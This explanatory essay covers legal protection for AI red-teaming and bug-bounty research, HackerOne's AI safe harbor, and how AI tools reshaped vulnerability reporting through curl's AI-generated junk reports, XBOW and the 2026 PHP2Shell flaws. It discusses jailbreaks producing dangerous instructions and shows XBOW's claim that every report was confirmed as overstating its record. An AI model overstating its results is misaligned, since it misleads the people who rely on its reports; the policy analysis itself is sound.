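The other dispute was over evidence. More than 350 AI researchers and professionals had signed an open letter saying that fear of legal action was discouraging research. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an advocacy group for security research, argued that the Office had not required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof in earlier rounds. Perlmutter accepted that such proof was not strictly necessary, but she found no concrete example of a project that section 1201 had stopped. This is hard to prove because people rarely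 publish accounts of research they decided not to do. Still, the supporters should have been able to find a few people among the signatories who would describe an abandoned project.

Perlmutter also warned that an unnecessary exemption could do damage by implying that similar research outside it was illegal. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen welcomed her reasoning and wrote that many common testing methods "do not violate Section 1201". Perlmutter had found a violation only "unlikely" on the evidence before her, and a court could disagree. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* pointed out that researchers who break encryption to study AI for non-security reasons probably remain at risk. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

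### From lobbying to a private safe harbor

In its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), sent in April, HackerOne had also asked the Justice Department to extend its 2022 charging policy to people who test AI for bias, toxic content, misinformation and other harms outside security. That October, HackerOne (2024) praised the department for revising its guidance on disclosure programs to address AI. A year later, in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), HackerOne told the White House science office that the charging policy still did not explicitly cover this testing and asked the office to lead a government-wide effort to fix this.

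HackerOne made broader requests in its 2025 comments on the US AI Action Plan. According to Cohen's summary in *HackerOne Comments on the U.S. AI Action Plan*, the company wanted government incentives for red teaming high-risk systems before release and periodically afterward. It also wanted standard procedures for reporting AI flaws, safe harbors for people who report them, and research funding for better testing tools. The incentives would have brought HackerOne business. Safe harbors were a less self-serving request, because they would also protect unpaid researchers and those who work through competitors.

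Enterprise Security Tech's *EU’s Draft AI Code Draws HackerOne’s Praise for Red-Teaming and Bug Bounties* (2025) reported that Cohen welcomed the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models because it kept frequent red teaming, secure channels for outside reports, bug bounties and protection for whistleblowers. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a clearer way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act, and the White House commitments gave them no comparable reason to follow through.

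With no new protection from American prosecutors, HackerOne (2026) launched its own safe harbor for AI research on January 20, more than a year after Mickos stepped down. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* limits the promise to systems the company owns or controls and to research reported while its program is active.

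HackerOne applies its older safe harbor, which covers security research, to new programs by default, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. In February 2026, HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* offered the AI version to governments as a model. The company cited Twitter's 2021 contest to show that outsiders could find problems beyond security.

The largest AI developers have their own rules. CyberScoop reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that OpenAI selects outside red teamers through an application process and commissions their work. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, security researchers should do no more than they need to prove a flaw and should coordinate with the company before publishing.

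American law still protects people who test a chatbot for security flaws more clearly than people who test it for racial bias. The Justice Department's 2022 policy covers good-faith security testers, who may also qualify for the copyright exemption. Bias testers cannot clearly rely on either. They have only Perlmutter's view that the usual methods fall outside section 1201, and whatever the chatbot's owner has promised.

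### Prosecutors, third parties and misuse

A company's promise does not bind prosecutors, but they have little reason to pursue someone whose supposed victim invited the test. Other companies pose a bigger legal risk, especially in AI. A bank's chatbot may run on a model from one company and servers from another, and the bank cannot waive their rights. HackerOne had raised the reverse case with the Copyright Office, in which a developer welcomes tests for bias but the businesses running its system do not. In such cases, HackerOne's safe harbor promises researchers help with a dispute, but only a change in the law could give them immunity.

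A company's promise can do more to prevent account bans than a change in the law can. Academics who supported an exemption had written that legal safe harbors "do not prevent account suspensions", and Perlmutter quoted them when she refused the exemption. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A company can remove that threat by changing its terms, and HackerOne's safe harbor requires companies to do this to a limited extent.

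Broad protection could also cover misuse. In its 2024 letter, HackerOne answered that protection would still require good faith, which rules out extortion and copying large volumes of data. This condition works fairly well for ordinary hacking, where mass copying leaves evidence. With AI, however, a researcher and a criminal may type the same jailbreak and receive the same dangerous instructions. The reporting requirement helps because it denies protection to anyone who keeps a technique secret, but a criminal could report one jailbreak and keep another secret.

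HackerOne says that a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, but it names no arbitrator and tells the two sides to consult common practice if they disagree. Companies can also be too generous in judging good faith, as Uber was when it paid data thieves through its bounty program. After the Senate hearing, Rice advised customers never to raise a bounty in response to a demand and to call law enforcement if they suspected extortion.

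Mickos used to tell nervous customers that criminals attack without an invitation. Similarly, someone who wants to jailbreak an AI system to commit a crime is unlikely to wait for a safe harbor, while a graduate student who fears a lawsuit might. The risk of misuse therefore seems to justify setting careful conditions on legal protection, but not refusing it.

Another objection is cost. The U.S. Copyright Office warned that if the law let strangers test systems without the owner's permission, heavy use could become expensive for companies and affect their ability to offer free or cheap services. HackerOne's version largely avoids this problem because each company chooses whether to take part and sets the scope of its own program. For the same reason, it does not protect people who test the systems of companies that do not want to be tested.

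## AI as a bug hunter: his forecast and what followed, 2023–2026

Mickos expected hackers to use AI as well as test it. In his November 2024 HumanX podcast, he said that AI would speed up coding, threat detection and automated defense, and that adversaries could use it as a weapon. He also expected it to help security teams sort the information they take in, and called reviewing it all "nearly an inhuman task" because there is so much of it.

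Mickos expected people to stay in charge of AI. In *HackerOne CEO Marten Mickos on Outmatching Cybercriminals*, a short NYSE video interview at the RSA security conference in May 2024, he said that "humans stand a level above AI" and that "you always need a human in the loop".

On the podcast, Mickos compared AI to traffic lights, which replaced the police officers who used to stand at intersections. He expected AI to likewise replace some roles and create others. The comparison fits awkwardly with his remark about the human in the loop, because nobody approves each change of a traffic light. Engineers set the timing, and the police deal with drivers who ignore the lights. People can be loosely in charge of an AI system in this way, or they can approve every decision it makes, which takes far more people. Mickos did not make clear which he meant. He stepped down as chief executive two days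 after the episode came out. He was due to speak at HumanX's next AI conference, where he hoped to hear about breakthroughs in areas such as protein engineering.

Hackers had already started using AI when Mickos made his forecast. *The Hacker Perspective on Generative AI and Cybersecurity*, by HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins, reports that in the company's 2023 survey, 53% of hackers said they used generative AI in some way, and 66% used it or meant to use it to write better reports. Prins gave the example of Jonathan Bouman, who had to hack an unfamiliar programming language at a live event. Bouman gave ChatGPT the documentation and asked where to start. The answer led him to a few minor bugs, and other hackers in the room helped him turn two of them into critical vulnerabilities. Another hacker, Tom Anthony, went further than Mickos and predicted that automated systems would read, analyze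 and report on source code wherever companies exposed it, which fairly described open source by 2026.

### What HackerOne built under Mickos

HackerOne launched an AI assistant called Hai in beta on February 27, 2024. The assistant helped with the work between receiving a report and fixing the flaw, as HackerOne's *Hai* described at the launch, but it did not look for flaws itself.

| Stage | What Hai was meant to do |
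|---|---|
| Arrival | Screen the report and add details that help staff sort it |
| Triage | Summarize the report, and reject invalid reports and duplicates with an explanation |
| Assessment | Explain the flaw in plain language, and turn a customer's question into a search of its reports |
| Repair | Suggest a fix suited to the flaw |
| Correspondence | Draft messages to the hacker in many languages |
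| After the repair | Write a template that lets Nuclei, an automated scanner, check whether the flaw has come back |

At the launch, HackerOne's analysts were already using Hai for summaries. The company expected Hai to later make many of the decisions to reject reports, which would free analysts to reproduce the real flaws. If Hai rejected a valid report, the flaw would stay open and the hacker who found it would go unpaid. HackerOne did not say that a person would approve each rejection, so the plan was closer to Mickos's traffic light than to his human in the loop.

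A security manager at Six Group, a financial company, said that Hai had significantly cut the time his team spent sifting through reports. HackerOne chose that testimonial and published no measurements with it.

### curl and the cost of a bad report

Hackers' use of AI soon made sorting bug reports much harder. The best-documented case is curl, an open-source tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has recorded what happened in a series of blog posts, including *The pressure* (2026).

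curl started its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and in its better years a little over 15% of reports were valid. That was already well below the Army's share of nearly three in ten in 2016. In 2025 curl's share fell below 5%. Many of the reports were what Stenberg called "AI slop", in which a chatbot had described a flaw that did not exist. Others came from people whom AI had misled less obviously. Debunking a single report could take a long time.

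Bounties encourage this once writing a report takes almost no effort. A report with a 2% chance of earning $500 is worth $10 on average, so hardly anyone would spend a day writing it, but plenty of people would spend a minute. Stenberg also complained of reporters who tried hard to present a minor finding as critical. HackerOne had encouraged a mild version of this when Prins praised an experiment in which a hacker asked ChatGPT what a flaw could cost a company and used the estimate to strengthen a report.

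Stenberg ended the bounty on January 31, 2026 and moved curl's reporting to GitHub. Prins told The Stack that there were ways to limit AI-written reports without ending payments, but that open-source projects might find them harder to use because of their open principles and limited resources. HackerOne's data partly supported him, showing that other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no comparable rise in reports over the previous year. But in April HackerOne suspended new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards. According to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, it did so after receiving a mixture of real discoveries and poor reports generated by AI.

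By then curl was back on HackerOne, still without paying bounties. It had returned on March 1 after finding GitHub's reporting tools inadequate. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the slop had stopped, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them were written with AI, and 15–16% were valid. In an informal poll, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

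Submissions dropped sharply in the weeks after the payments ended, so ending them probably removed some of the junk. But that cannot explain why good reports then became much more common, in curl and elsewhere. Better models are the likelier cause. The large number of unpaid reports also supports Mickos's 2017 claim that open-source projects would often not need cash rewards to attract hackers.

If a report takes t hours to check and a share v of reports is valid, finding each valid flaw takes t/v hours of triage on average. The table below uses curl's approximate shares of valid reports. The numbers of reports, the half hour to check each one, and the eight hours to repair each valid flaw are illustrative.

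| Period | Reports | Valid share | Valid flaws | Triage hours | Triage hours per valid flaw | Repair hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap AI reports | 100 | 15% | 15 | 50 | 3.3 | 120 |
| Many poor AI reports | 300 | 5% | 15 | 150 | 10 | 120 |
| Many good AI reports | 400 | 15% | 60 | 200 | 3.3 | 480 |

With poor reports, the project learns of the same 15 flaws but spends three times as long finding them among the rest. At $100 an hour, also illustrative, triage for each valid flaw rises from about $333 to $1,000, before any bounty. With good reports, the cost per flaw returns to about $333, but the total work quadruples from 170 hours to 680, most of it repair. A tool like Hai can reduce the triage hours but does much less to reduce repair time.

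In Stenberg's later account of curl, which resembles the bottom row, the humans in the loop had become the bottleneck. Reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. He had to verify each claim and judge its importance, and for a real flaw he also had to write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and draft a public advisory. This work filled almost all his days, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. None of the flaws found in the last few years was worse than medium severity, and Stenberg pointed out that every repair makes curl better.

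### An AI system at the top of HackerOne's rankings

Some AI systems submit reports that are much better than slop. In June 2025, one called XBOW reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking (Abdullahi, 2025, *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard*). XBOW, made by a company of the same name, tests websites without access to their source code. It then came first in the global ranking for the second quarter, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025).

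XBOW published its results in *The Road to Top 1*. Of nearly 1,060 reports, the programs' owners had resolved 130 and accepted another 303 as valid. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative, meaning they saw no need to act, and 36 as not applicable. Most of the rest were awaiting a decision. Owners had accepted about 49% of the reports they had judged, and many of the duplicates were presumably real flaws that someone else had reported first. That is an excellent record, but it doesn't support the company's statement in the same post that program owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

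XBOW does well because it checks its findings before reporting them. For example, if it suspects that an attacker could make a web page run malicious code, it opens the page in an automated browser to see whether the code runs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work on XBOW, said in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* that there were "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" when they report a vulnerability. XBOW in effect does much of the triage that curl's worst reporters left entirely to Stenberg.

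XBOW's security staff still reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne required for automated tools, and helped interpret the programs' rules. One program removed XBOW for breaking a ban on automatic scanners. The system could scan thousands of web applications at once, so its first place shows that it found more valid flaws than individual people did, but not necessarily harder ones. Owners did rate 296 of its findings over 90 days as high or critical, about a third of those they classified.

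Waisman wrote that XBOW "isn't here to replace pentesters or researchers" and that it frees them from routine work. Mickos had said much the same about AI in general, and their companies both had customers who employed pentesters or researchers. After reaching the top rank, XBOW stopped competing for rank and concentrated on testing customers' software before release, so the flaws it catches there will never reach a bug bounty.

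AI systems found far more in 2026. In April, according to CERT-EU, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had autonomously discovered thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, some in decades-old code. Anthropic did not release the model publicly, but gave twelve partners and more than 40 other organizations access for defensive work. The results depended heavily on the code, though. Mythos found only one low-severity flaw in its first scan of curl, which Stenberg credited to decades of careful engineering.

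### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, AI-assisted research set off an emergency for PHP, the open-source programming language behind about 70% of websites. On October 21, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, in one of them, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could make PHP leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid.

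The security firm Calif found the first flaw in August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI lets defenders find such flaws before criminals do. Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and that no model could yet find "all bugs" from simple prompts. Each company's account makes what it sells look good, but Calif's is more informative because it used only generally available models, so other people could have done the same.

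Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that signs of one flaw went back to a 2024 security audit, though nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server. PHP's security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking other software or causing new problems. Few developers knew the relevant code well enough, and they had other duties, so work stalled and restarted for months. The AI-assisted researchers' main contribution on this flaw was therefore to show how dangerous it was.

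After Calif's report, PHP's developers and the largest web hosts prepared patches in private. But warnings spread before the public release, and over two days companies and governments took websites offline. Some attackers already knew about the flaws, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. According to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026), these attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

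The mass hacking that Whittaker and others had expected did not follow at first. Whittaker credited the private preparation and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Even so, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls. At the end of October many servers still lacked the patch. In December the industry was still debating whether it had overreacted, a question Irei (2026) posed in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The reaction looks reasonable because attacks had started before the fix.

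*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the release, explains that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce it before anyone gives a verdict. This keeps a human in the loop for every report, but the team is small and consists of volunteers and contractors. Whittaker noted that PHP's bug reports were increasing while its number of contributors stayed about the same.

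### Fixing flaws becomes the constraint

Kara Sprague, Mickos's successor, focused on the same problem in a May 2026 McKinsey interview, *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*. The hard part, she said, was now fixing vulnerabilities before attackers could act, rather than finding them. She said that reports submitted to HackerOne had risen 76% in a year while the valid share held steady, which would mean customers had about 76% more real flaws to fix. She blamed much of the delay on handoffs between the people who find, file, rank and patch a flaw, because work piles up at each handoff.

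Sprague also said that the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to less than a day. PHP's defenders had about two months between Calif's discovery and the first known attacks, but the patch came four days after those attacks.

HackerOne sells help with checking and repairing flaws, so Sprague had a commercial reason to stress the problem, but the experience of curl and PHP supports her. Katie Moussouris made much the same complaint about bug bounties in 2018, when Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, was telling senators how many flaws his hackers could find.

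AI may speed up repairs as well. Sprague thought it could reliably propose fixes for new projects but could not safely untangle old, complex systems without expert oversight. PHP is one such system. In 2024 its developers had ideas for a fix but no safe way to choose between them, and another patch written by a model would not have settled which risk to accept on behalf of millions of websites.

### What is left for human hackers

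Moussouris is now one of the more optimistic people about human hackers. In TechFinitive's *Don't panic, says Katie Moussouris*, she said that many companies that had laid off security staff in their enthusiasm for AI were hiring again. She said people were proving cheaper than AI and better at finding flaws, judging their severity and working out how attackers might use them. This is her impression of the market, and she gave no figures. Her claim about severity is the most convincing, since the importance of a flaw depends on what the system does and what data it holds. Calif's experience with PHP is better evidence that human expertise still helps find serious flaws.

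Sprague expected people to hunt less by hand and spend more time building AI tools that look for complex flaws, such as errors in a system's logic or design. She said nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers already used frontier models. She also expected companies to pay more for complex findings and less for simple ones that AI can handle. This change favors the best hackers and will make it harder for beginners to earn money from simple bugs while they learn.

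Her forecast is compatible with Mickos's because both leave the most difficult work to people. But far fewer people would be needed "a level above AI." XBOW needed staff to review its reports, and a handful of reviewers can check what it used to take many hackers to find.

AI also weakens the probability argument that Mickos gave the Senate, which relied on hackers noticing different things. Hackers who use the same few models are likely to notice the same things. curl now receives duplicate reports so detailed that Stenberg thinks people could not have written them unaided, and the two teams that found the PHP flaws within weeks of each other had both used GPT-5.6 Sol. Another hacker with the same model adds little unless they know something the model would miss, as Calif did about PHP's past. If several researchers have reported a flaw, an attacker may well find it before the owner repairs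 it, because criminals can use these models too.
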